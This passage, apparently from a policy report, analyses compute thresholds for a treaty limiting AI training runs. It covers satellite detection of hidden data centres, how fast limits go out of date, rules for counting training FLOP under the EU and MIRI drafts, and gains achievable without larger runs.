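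The ban also needs a margin for progress made before it takes effect, which MIRI imagines happening one to two years after it chose the numbers. If methods become three times as efficient each year, 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what used to take between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a range that includes both of the models just mentioned. The margin would therefore be gone when the treaty started, and MIRI's limit would in practice hold new models at roughly the level of those two. This is less drastic than the number suggests.

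The threshold should also be high enough that people don't break the rules by accident. A group of 16 H100 chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, MIRI's threshold for monitoring, and few hobbyists have that many chips. Miotti and Wasil's lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP would be easier to cross. At the same speed per chip, a single H100 would pass it in under twelve days, so a student could easily become subject to a treaty without knowing it existed.

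### How small a run can inspectors notice?

MIRI says it gave little weight to whether inspectors could detect a forbidden run, although it accepts that this favours a higher limit. Detection deserves more weight, because states are unlikely to give up large training runs if they expect their rivals to do them in secret.

Satellite images reveal data centres mainly through their cooling equipment, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts of power and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips has coolers like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one study, software that searched satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

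The table shows how long hidden sites of different sizes would take to reach each proposed limit, as well as 10^26 FLOP, if their chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed.

| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
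| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

Training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, though a military project might accept one. To reach 10^26 FLOP in about that time, a site needs 10,000 chips, and satellites can usually detect a site that large. To enforce a ban at 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to find a site small enough to fit in a single shipping container.

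Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, the largest of which could reach even 10^27 FLOP in less than ten months. This is because perhaps a million AI chips would remain unaccounted for. They report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and many of the rest are probably traceable too. However, their estimate of what satellites can find rests on one piece of public research, and intelligence agencies may do considerably better.

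### How fast a limit goes out of date

If methods improve by a factor of *r* each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls to 1/*r*^*t* of its present level after *t* years. It falls a hundredfold after ln 100 / ln *r* years. For *r* = 3, that is 4.2 years, so a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22, MIRI's threshold for monitoring, in early 2031.

The threefold rate is a 2024 estimate for language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. MIRI cites it but says that progress appears much faster in more recent data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly twofold to sixfold. The tenfold rate in the last row of the table only illustrates what "much faster" could mean.

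| Yearly improvement | Time for 10^24 FLOP to fall to 10^22 | What a run of 10^24 FLOP could match after five years, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.6 years | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 8 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Tenfold | 2 years | 10^29 FLOP |

A ban that looks severe today could thus become permissive within five years. At the threefold rate, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would then be equivalent to a larger run than those behind most of the Claude models of 2026. At the sixfold rate, it would be equivalent to a run about 15 times the size of Grok 4's. Over the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* aims to gain, threefold annual progress would compound to a factor of 3.5 billion, so no fixed limit could last that long on its own.

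Cheaper chips add to the problem. Aguirre cites an estimate that the same computing performance costs about 30 per cent less each year. If that continued for 4.2 years while training methods became three times as efficient each year, a capability that costs $60 million to train today would cost about $135,000.

These projections could be wrong in either direction. The rates measure how quickly developers learn to match an existing model's abilities with less compute, and progress towards abilities that no model has yet may happen at a different rate. A treaty would also affect the rate. Researchers could no longer test new methods in very large runs, which should slow them down, but developers held below the limit would have a strong reason to get more out of each FLOP. MIRI would restrict research partly to prevent such efficiency gains.

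### Too high or too low

A limit that is too high could permit the disaster it was meant to prevent. How likely that is depends on how much compute one thinks superintelligence needs. Suppose a drafter thinks it would take between 10^26 and 10^32 FLOP with today's methods, and considers each of the six factors of ten in that range equally likely. A ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP would then leave a one in six chance that a developer could build superintelligence legally. If methods improve threefold a year, the range moves down by a factor of ten about every two years, so the chance rises to one in three after two years and one in two after four. A ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP would leave no chance for the first four years.

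The range is invented, but the exercise shows how much delay a lower limit adds. At the threefold rate, setting the limit ten times lower adds about two years before a given capability becomes legal to train. At the sixfold rate, it adds 15 months. The thousandfold difference between the proposals therefore amounts to about six years of delay at the threefold rate and a little under four at the sixfold rate.

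That delay comes with restrictions on ordinary work. As the six cases above showed, a ban at 10^24 FLOP would already cover some protein models and could cover a large speech transcriber, while a ban at 10^27 would cover none of them. More scientific models will pass 10^24 as chips get cheaper, so a low limit will restrict more scientific work each year while giving less protection against the most efficient developers.

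A limit set too low is much easier to correct than one set too high. States can raise a low limit later, and the main loss is a few years of useful models. If the limit is too high, they can't take back a superintelligence, or even an ordinary model once its developer has published the parameters. This is a good reason to start low for anyone who takes the danger seriously. But a limit low enough to annoy hospitals and universities would lose the treaty much of its support, and states might refuse to sign it.

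Setting several thresholds with different consequences can make this choice easier. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), experts generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose and measure. For instance, one might trigger an examination and another a halt in development.

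Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* take a similar approach, examining runs between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP and banning only larger ones. The MIRI draft sets both thresholds a thousand times lower, at 10^22 and 10^24. A sensible compromise might be to examine runs from 10^24 and ban them from 10^26. That would catch the large general models of 2025 and allow most scientific ones after a check, and satellites could find most sites able to break the ban. But it would leave more room for a dangerous system than MIRI would accept.

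### Building up to the limit

Any sharp limit tempts people to build right up to it. The Washington Naval Treaty restricted cruisers (medium-sized warships) to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns. Most earlier cruisers had been smaller, but the main naval powers soon built new ones at or near 10,000 tons, and some Italian and Japanese ships secretly exceeded that weight. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that several countries had broken the treaty, in spirit or outright, before Japan gave notice that it would leave.

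Naval designers also worked hard to fit more guns, armour and speed into the permitted weight. AI developers would likewise try to get more capability out of the permitted FLOP. A company that now competes by training larger models would have to compete by training better ones of the same size, and whatever it learned would make the limit less effective.

The proposed limits restrict the size of each training run but not the number of runs. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, a company could train 50 models with 9 × 10^23 each. Together they would not match one model trained with 50 times the compute, but the company could try 50 designs and keep the best, or train 50 specialists that work together. The 1922 naval treaty left a similar gap. It limited the total tonnage of each navy's battleships, but for cruisers it limited only the size of each ship, so countries could build as many as they could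 afford until they agreed to limit the total in 1930.

Drafters should therefore assume that many developers will train exactly at the limit and ask whether that would be safe. They should not set the limit at the level they consider dangerous and hope that most developers stay well below it. Requiring developers to report runs above a lower threshold also helps, because inspectors then see the runs just under the ban. It does not help when a developer miscalculates and exceeds the limit by a few per cent, which the counting rules have to address.

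### Who can change the number

Every detailed proposal provides for changing the limit. Miotti and Wasil would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. They also want a future agency that could adjust both thresholds, and lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that people could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Aguirre would have an international agency agree on the limits with member states. The agency could lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could offer something like a mathematical proof of safety.

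Neither plan explains how to calculate the new limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts could use a broad set of capability tests. Suppose the best score from a run of 10^25 FLOP is 60, and a year later a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP reaches the same score. The panel would lower the limit from 10^25 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't trust such tests to decide whether a model is safe, because nobody can test for an unknown danger, but here the panel would use them only to compare one model with another. They still recommend a substantial safety margin. Developers would have good reason to hide their most efficient methods from the panel, since every improvement they revealed would lower the limit for everyone.

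The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, has the fastest procedure. The director of the international body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts thirty days unless the executive council approves keeping it longer. The council at first consists of the United States and China, and either can block approval.

If a laboratory published a method that cut training compute tenfold, the director could lower the ban from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP on 1 March. If China objected, the limit would go back to 10^24 at the end of the month. A developer that wanted to use the new method would only have to wait, because a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 modern chips takes about eight days. The draft doesn't specify whether a member could veto the change before the thirty days were over, which could make the emergency power useless, or whether the director could declare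 it again afterwards, which could make it permanent. Negotiators would need to settle both points.

The experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. MIRI gives the final say to two governments. This is probably unavoidable because only those two can make the treaty effective, but the treaty could at least require the director to publish an independent panel's recommendation. A government that vetoed a lower limit would then have to explain why it disagreed with the panel.

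The EU's AI Act has a procedure of this kind. The European Commission can change the 10^25 line, or add other benchmarks, through a delegated act. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite this as a model because it does not need a full vote of Parliament, although Parliament and the member governments can still object. But the line was still at 10^25 in December 2026, more than two years after the Act entered into force. At the threefold rate, a run of that size can now match one about 13 times larger from August 2024.

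There are reasons to move the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold in either direction. The Act targets models that match the most advanced ones, and those have mostly grown larger, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But developers can now get more capability from 10^25 FLOP than before, which is a reason to lower it if the concern is a fixed level of danger. Leaving it unchanged subjects modest models above it to duties meant for the leading ones and lets some efficient models below it escape those duties. A treaty against superintelligence should state that its limit is tied to the level of danger rather than to the frontier, or its members will have to reargue the threshold every year.

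Drafters could also write the changes into the treaty from the start. The limit might fall by 0.3 per cent a day, or a factor of three over a year, unless the parties agreed to stop it. Any party with a veto could then keep the reductions going. Small daily steps would also remove the incentive to rush through a large run just before a big cut. However, negotiators would have to guess the rate of progress in advance, and violations would become harder to detect as the limit fell. A ban that began at 10^26 FLOP would be down to 10^24 after 4.2 years, and inspectors would then have to look for hardware small enough to fit in containers.

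### When to relax the limits

Most supporters of a limit want it to end eventually, even if only after decades, but few have said how states would know when to end it. Finke found that none of eight earlier sets of agreements, on weapons and on the environment, contains a condition for success that would end the treaty. They mainly provide for a member that wants to leave early.

A good condition for relaxing the limits would track the danger and let every member check whether developers had met it, but these aims conflict. A fixed date is clear, but it has nothing to do with safety, and companies could spend the year before it stockpiling chips. A consensus among experts would track the danger better, though governments might not accept the experts' judgement or agree on whom to ask. An absence of accidents would be weak evidence that larger models are safe, and somebody who wanted to keep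 the limits could cause an accident on purpose.

Safety tests can mislead too. Finke describes one in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that made the first test its condition for raising the limit would have raised it too early.

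Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limits would last five years. During that time, a new organisation, founded at the start, would propose conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the treaty for two more years or let it end.

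This is a reasonable way to start a treaty, but five years is a long time to keep the limit fixed. At the threefold annual rate, a fixed limit would in effect loosen by a factor of 243 over that period without anyone having agreed to loosen it. Finke recognises that better methods and data would continue to improve models under a compute limit. The organisation would have to lower the limit during those years just to keep the danger constant, and the recommendation doesn't provide for that.

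A member could also leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke bases this period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, so that members could respond if a country outside the treaty started to build one. The same clause would help a member that wanted to break out. Such a member could collect 100,000 chips for permitted work, give notice, and finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP within about five months of that notice. Finke would leave the clause out if no country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

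### Who gains when nobody can agree

The effect of a deadlock depends on what happens by default. Under Finke's plan, the treaty ends if the members can't agree to continue it, so a government that wants to race only has to refuse every proposal. Under the MIRI draft, the limits stay where they are, so a deadlock favors whoever opposes the proposed change, whether it would raise the limits or lower them.

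If one government blocks a lower limit, the developers with the best methods gain, because they get the most out of the compute that remains legal. Those could be American companies, which currently have better models, or Chinese ones, which have had more practice working with few chips. A country that secretly planned to leave the treaty would also gain, since its engineers could keep working close to the forbidden level.

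If one government blocks a higher limit, whoever already has the strongest models benefits. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average. The United States could preserve that lead for years by repeatedly judging safety research to be inadequate. Companies whose models predate the treaty would profit too, because nobody could legally train a better model.

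A government may also refuse to approve a new threshold to win a concession on something else, even if it has no view on the number. For example, China could refuse to approve a lower limit until the United States eased its chip export controls. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after six months of bargaining developers could do about 1.7 times as much with the compute they were already allowed.

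## Counting the computation in a training run

Two governments that agree on a limit of 10^24 FLOP can still disagree about whether a particular run exceeds it. Developers estimate the total, and their estimate depends on which computation they include. Some of these choices change the total by a few per cent, and others by more than tenfold.

### Two ways to estimate the total

One method starts from the model. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. This gives a short formula:

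Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. DeepSeek-V3 is instead a mixture of experts. It sends each token through only a few of its many smaller networks, so it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

- Active parameters only: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
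- All parameters: 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

The lower figure is right, because the chips do no arithmetic with the parameters that a token skips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU, recommends counting only active parameters. The European Commission's version of the formula uses the total number of parameters, but the Commission offers it only for dense models. Mistakenly applying it to DeepSeek-V3 would put the model at six times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, when the correct figure is a third of the threshold.

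The other method starts from the hardware:

Training compute = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Chips never run at their peak speed for long, because they have to wait for data and for one another. Large language models typically reach 20 to 60 per cent of that peak, according to Erben and colleagues.

The MIRI draft would leave groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Each chip has a peak speed of about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, roughly double its speed with the more common 16-bit numbers. At half of that peak, 16 chips perform 16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5, or about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. They reach 10^22 FLOP, the draft's threshold for monitoring, in 7.3 days, and 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for prohibition, in two years. Scher and colleagues call these assumptions "realistic but optimistic". At half of the 16-bit peak, the same chips would take 15 days and four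 years.

The two methods rarely give the same result. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. One reason is that the formula leaves out some of the work the chips do. For example, engineers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. If they repeat the whole prediction step, the chips do a third more work than the formula counts. The European Commission lets developers leave this repeated work out of their totals.

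Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates and want regulators to use the geometric mean (the square root of their product) as the official total. If the estimates were 1 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, the official total would be 1.18 × 10^24. In their annex, however, they recommend the harmonic mean, which gives 1.17 × 10^24. The difference is trivial, but a treaty would have to specify which mean to use.

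Averaging the two estimates does not show which is closer to the truth. Inspectors would learn more by asking why they differ, which Erben and colleagues also suggest doing. DeepSeek trained its model on 2,048 H800 chips. At a plausible 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, the chips would need about 46 days to perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If the company's records showed the chips busy for 90 days, it would have to explain what the chips were used for during the other 44 days.

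### What existing rules include

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines have the most detailed counting rules. They are not binding, but the Commission will enforce the AI Act according to them. For the 10^23 threshold, which helps to identify general-purpose models, developers count only the computation that directly contributes to changing the parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, they count all computation that contributed to the model's abilities, so one model can have two official totals.

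American state laws cover the subject much more briefly. California's frontier AI law, *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025), counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". New York adopted nearly the same wording in March 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Neither definition includes a formula or a margin of error. The MIRI draft defines a training run broadly, but its only rule for adding up the operations concerns number formats.

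| Item | European Commission | California and New York | Scher and colleagues (MIRI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | Every operation counts once | Integer and floating-point operations count, with no conversion | 16-bit equivalent or actual number, whichever is higher |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Synthetic data | Generating it counts, unless the data are public | No rule | No rule |
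| Abandoned runs | Don't count | No rule | Each run has its own total |
| Learning from another model | Training the other model doesn't count | No rule | No rule |
| Merged models | Training of the combined parts counts | No rule | No rule |
| Later modification | Counts if the same developer does it; a one-third test applies to others | Counts | Separate limit for models older than the treaty |

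All these rules concern training. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing compute thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty on inference. The computation a model uses to answer questions doesn't count toward its total unless the answers later become training material.

### Number formats

Computers can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Shorter formats are less precise but faster. The European Commission counts every operation once, whatever the format. Erben and colleagues support this because models trained with the same number of operations in different formats perform almost equally well.

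The MIRI draft also counts an 8-bit operation as one, because it uses the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A 32-bit operation probably counts as two. The draft adjusts chip speeds for the length of the numbers, but Scher and colleagues don't specify whether the same adjustment applies to training. This matters mostly for scientific models, which more often need 32-bit precision. A weather model trained with 6 × 10^23 32-bit operations would be under 10^24 by the Commission's method but over it by MIRI's, at 1.2 × 10^24, if each operation counts as two.

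Erben and colleagues depart from equal counting for one experimental kind of model, which stores most of its parameters in a single bit each. They suggest reducing the six in the formula to as little as 0.16. However, that number comes from a comparison of energy use. Using less energy per operation does not reduce the number of operations, so a treaty that counts operations should not lower the count for energy efficiency.

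### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Every rule in the table counts the step of reinforcement learning in which a model learns from its attempts at a task. The state laws and the MIRI draft don't specify whether generating those attempts also counts. The European Commission doesn't mention generating attempts, but its general rule on everything that contributed to a model's abilities seems to cover it.

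Generating training data can take most of the computation in a training run. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and 10^11 to learn from it. By that estimate, counting only the learning would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation.

Synthetic data raise the same question. A model generates these training texts, often for training a different model. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of the computation needed to train on a token, but developers may discard most of the generated text. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, and the computation for all 100 counts. If both models are the same size and the samples are equally long, generating the 100 samples takes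 more than three times as much computation as training on the ten.

Erben and colleagues had recommended leaving out the computation used to generate synthetic data unless the data depends on the current state of the model in training. They would count the computation behind AlphaGo Zero's games, which met that test, but not the computation behind a collection of synthetic textbooks, which any developer could buy and use like text written by people. They also doubt that an auditor could tell which texts a model had written. Their study was one of six that informed the guidelines, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, but the Commission did not adopt this recommendation. The AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count, and the Commission excludes only public synthetic data, for much the same reason that Erben and colleagues gave.

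The Commission's rule is better for a treaty about dangerous abilities, because a model trained on carefully selected synthetic text gets part of its ability from the computation that produced the text. The rule is also harder to enforce, because inspectors would need records from the chips that generated the text, perhaps a year earlier and in another country.

### Abandoned runs and learning from other models

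Developers abandon many runs because an experiment fails or they find a better method. The European Commission doesn't count the computation in an abandoned run if the run improved the final model only through what people learned from it. It also excludes safety tests and other evaluations that don't improve the model. Erben and colleagues agree that abandoned work shouldn't count, and they regard it as a contribution to the field in general.

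This makes the official total much smaller than the computation a company needed to develop the model, since experiments account for most of what AI companies spend on computing. That is acceptable if the treaty limits individual models. A treaty meant to slow research would need a second count covering all of a laboratory's computation. An abandoned run can also exceed a limit by itself. Under the MIRI draft, a company that abandoned a run at 2 × 10^24 FLOP would already have used twice the permitted amount, even if it deleted the result.

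In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The European Commission does not count the computation that trained the teacher toward the student's total. Before its 2026 amendment, New York's law treated some students of frontier models as frontier models themselves, but only those with "similar or equivalent capabilities" (quoted in the law firm Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026).

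Neither approach is satisfactory for a ban. Always counting the teacher's computation would outlaw every student of a large model, including a tiny one that only sorts email. If the teacher's computation is never counted, the total is a poor guide to what the student can do. New York's first version at least used the student's capabilities as a criterion, and inspectors could test for those once training had begun.

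### Merged models

When engineers combine several trained models into one, the European Commission adds up the computation used to train all of them. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, makes two specialised versions with another 10^23 each, and averages their parameters. The developer has used 8 × 10^23 FLOP in total. But if an official added the full history of each version, the base would count twice and the total would be 1.4 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues recommend counting a shared base only once, and a treaty should state this rule.

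Erben and colleagues are less consistent about using finished models as the starting experts in a mixture of experts. If a developer combines ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, they would by default count only the largest, or 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's rule, the total is 10^26. They argue that the combined model mainly uses abilities its parts already have, but concede that regulators may need to count the sum if developers exploit the rule. A treaty should count the sum from the start, because a mistake about superintelligence is hard to undo.

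### Later changes and the one-third rule

Rules add together the computation from related runs because a model keeps much of what it learned in earlier stages. Its abilities depend on all the stages, regardless of how many there were or who carried them out, so the computation used in any single stage would be a poor measure of the finished model.

The European Commission counts the compute from everything a developer does to a model, before or after release. It holds a second company responsible only for changes that use more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant EU threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for top-tier models and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

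The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of new text takes more computation in a larger model, so a fixed number would treat the same change to models of different sizes differently. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the threshold at present. When one does, the new duties mostly concern the modification itself, but a modified version of a top-tier model is also in the top tier.

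California's vetoed bill, S.B. 1047, instead set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. This is almost the same as the EU's threshold, one third of the original model's training compute, if the original took 10^26 FLOP. But the EU's threshold rises with the size of the original, and for a model the size of Grok 4 it is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than five times the bill's.

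Both tests help decide who has to do the paperwork. For a treaty, however, the model's abilities after the change matter, so the treaty should add the second company's computation to the first company's total. Developers would then have to pass on a record of past computation with each model. Officials would often have only a rough estimate for models that predate the treaty, which is one reason to give those models a separate limit, as the MIRI draft does.

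The computation used to modify an existing model also has to be counted differently. Developers often change a small part of a model and keep the other parameters fixed. According to Erben and colleagues, each fixed parameter still requires about four operations per token, compared with six for each adjusted parameter. If a developer adjusted 1 per cent of a model's parameters and applied the usual formula to those alone, the result would be far too low.

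### One model with two totals

The table applies the Commission's rules, and those that Erben and colleagues recommended, to a hypothetical dense model with 100 billion parameters. Its developer first abandons a test run. It then uses an older model of the same size to generate 15 trillion tokens of training text, keeps a tenth of that text and publishes none of it. It trains the new model on 12 trillion tokens, including the text it kept. During reinforcement learning, the new model generates 2 trillion tokens of attempts and is trained on all of them.

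| Work | FLOP | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned test run | 2.0 × 10^24 | Left out | Left out |
| Writing the practice text | 3.0 × 10^24 | Counts | Left out |
| Pre-training | 7.2 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Writing the attempts | 0.4 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Training on the attempts | 1.2 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Official total | | 11.8 × 10^24 | 8.8 × 10^24 |

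With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the model is illegal under the first set of rules and legal under the second, though nobody has miscalculated or hidden anything. The experts and the Commission differed this much while working on the same law, so rival governments could easily differ by more.

Erben and colleagues would also excuse developers from detailed tracking of minor items that together use less than 20 per cent of the total. Reinforcement learning makes up 18 per cent of their total for this model, so the developer might report only 7.2 × 10^24. This exemption is a sensible way to reduce paperwork in a law that aims to identify roughly the right models, but it is too generous for a ban, because in this example it lowers the official total by about half as much as the dispute over synthetic data does.

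### What a treaty annex must settle

- **Operations.** How do developers convert between number formats, and do integer operations count?
- **Parameters.** Do they count only the parameters in use, and how do they treat the fixed ones?
- **Generated material.** Does the computation that produced synthetic data and reinforcement learning attempts count, and which records prove it?
- **Repeated work.** If a run crashes and resumes from a saved copy, does the lost work count?
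- **Related runs.** When do two runs belong to one model, and who keeps the total when a model changes hands?
- **Merged models.** Does a shared base count once?
- **Teachers.** Does a student model inherit anything from the model it learned from?
- **Conflicting estimates.** Which figure applies if the model and the hardware give different totals?
- **Timing.** When must developers report, and what happens if a run uses more than they forecast?

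In the EU, developers must estimate a training run's total computation before pre-training starts and tell the European Commission within two weeks if they expect to pass the threshold. If they don't expect to pass it, they keep track of the total during training. The MIRI draft also requires an advance estimate but does not specify how accurate it must be.

Estimates of training computation would contain some error even if every counting rule were settled. The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes to be accurate within 30 per cent. It also asks for two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, although the second figure means little with so wide a margin. With the same margin and a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a developer could be confident of staying below the limit only if its estimate were under about 7.7 × 10^23, and an inspector could be confident that a run had exceeded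 it only if the estimate were above about 1.4 × 10^24. If an estimate fell between those figures, governments could argue in good faith about whether anyone had broken the treaty, as the United States and the Soviet Union argued over the size of nuclear tests.

Inspectors who knew only the number of chips and the length of the run would estimate the computation less accurately. The chips could have run at anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent of their peak speed, so the highest estimate would be three times the lowest. With access to the chips' activity records, their estimate could be much more accurate, probably with an error below 30 per cent.

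An error of 30 per cent is small compared with the other uncertainties in a compute limit. If methods become three times as efficient each year, developers gain 30 per cent in about three months. The error matters mainly because each run must be either legal or illegal under a treaty. The annex could therefore set a planning limit below the legal one. Inspectors would approve a run only if its estimated computation were under 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, keep a running total during training, and stop the run at 10^24. A developer that had miscalculated would be unable to finish its run but would not have broken the treaty.

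## Adding rules for chips, research and use

Even if inspectors counted every operation correctly, a limit on training runs would block only one way of making AI more capable. Developers could still run a finished model for longer on each task, train it further at low cost, use it to teach a smaller model, or find methods that get more out of each FLOP. This is the most serious objection to a treaty that covers only training runs. Drafters have responded by adding rules on chips, research and the use of AI, which would bind far more people than the limit on training runs.

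### Gains without a larger run

A trained model often solves more problems if it can reason for longer, or try many times and give the most common answer. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 88 per cent when it used 172 times as much computation per puzzle. A treaty that limits only training runs would not prevent such gains.

The high price of those extra 12 points is somewhat reassuring. Peter Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, points out that if a model needs an enormous amount of inference to become dangerous, perhaps only large clusters can supply it, and inspectors would already be monitoring those. A model that is dangerous in ordinary use is a harder problem. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few can run the trained model.

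Post-training can greatly improve a model for little money. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning had raised its base model's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, from 16 per cent to more than 70. It later said that turning that model, DeepSeek-V3, into its reasoning model, R1, had cost about $294,000, roughly 5 per cent of the cost of training V3. A 2023 survey of older techniques by Tom Davidson and colleagues found that most raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Any extra training typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original run. But reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answers, so a model that improves greatly at mathematics may improve less at planning or persuasion.

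Developers can then pass such a gain on to a smaller model. DeepSeek used R1 to prepare 800,000 examples and trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family to imitate them. The small model scored 73 per cent on the same competition, whereas reinforcement learning applied directly to it had reached only 47. Models trained this way usually don't surpass the model they imitate, and this one didn't, but it came close to R1's score of 80. Even if the examples averaged 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained the model on them three times, this training took less than 5 × 10^21 FLOP, too little to need reporting under the MIRI draft.

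Better algorithms can advance the frontier, and researchers have not needed much computation to find them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the computation used in the paper that introduced each one. About half would have been possible under a cap of either eight H100 chips or the compute used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The experiments that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, 1/250 of the lowest threshold in the MIRI draft.

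These figures understate the work involved, because they leave out failed experiments and many later tests at larger scale. The computation used to develop innovations has also grown by a factor of about two and a half each year. If that growth continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take about 10^24 FLOP, and Barnett thinks a cap at that level might slow progress. But that cap would apply to all the computation a researcher uses in some period, whereas the MIRI draft limits only single runs.

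Some evidence is more favorable to a limit on training runs alone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer from an older design, the LSTM, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Both help more in larger runs. Methods may therefore have seemed to improve every year partly because the runs grew, and holding runs at one size could slow the improvement. However, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that some advances don't depend on scale, so researchers could continue to improve models even if the supply of computation froze.

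AI systems that do AI research could speed up all of this. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that the first systems able to automate AI development completely might create dramatically better ones within months, without any additional chips. Progress would be limited by the computing power available for experiments and the months it takes to train each new generation. Forethought considers both obstacles surmountable, partly because better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments and training require. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives the end of 2028 as his median forecast for full automation, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If he is even roughly right, a treaty signed now would have to deal with fully automated AI research.

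### Registering small clusters of chips

The MIRI draft deals with small runs partly by controlling the hardware. States would have to declare any linked group of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, and the owner would have to keep it in a facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A single server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips already exceeds the limit, so the rule would apply to university departments, biotechnology firms and small cloud companies that could not afford a frontier run.

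States would have 120 days to find these clusters and list the location, type and number of chips, then update the list every 90 days. Moving AI chips, even within a country, would require 14 days' notice and the international body's approval. Nobody could scrap a broken chip without supervision. Owners would keep their property. Large data centres could stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very onerous because cloud customers already work that way.

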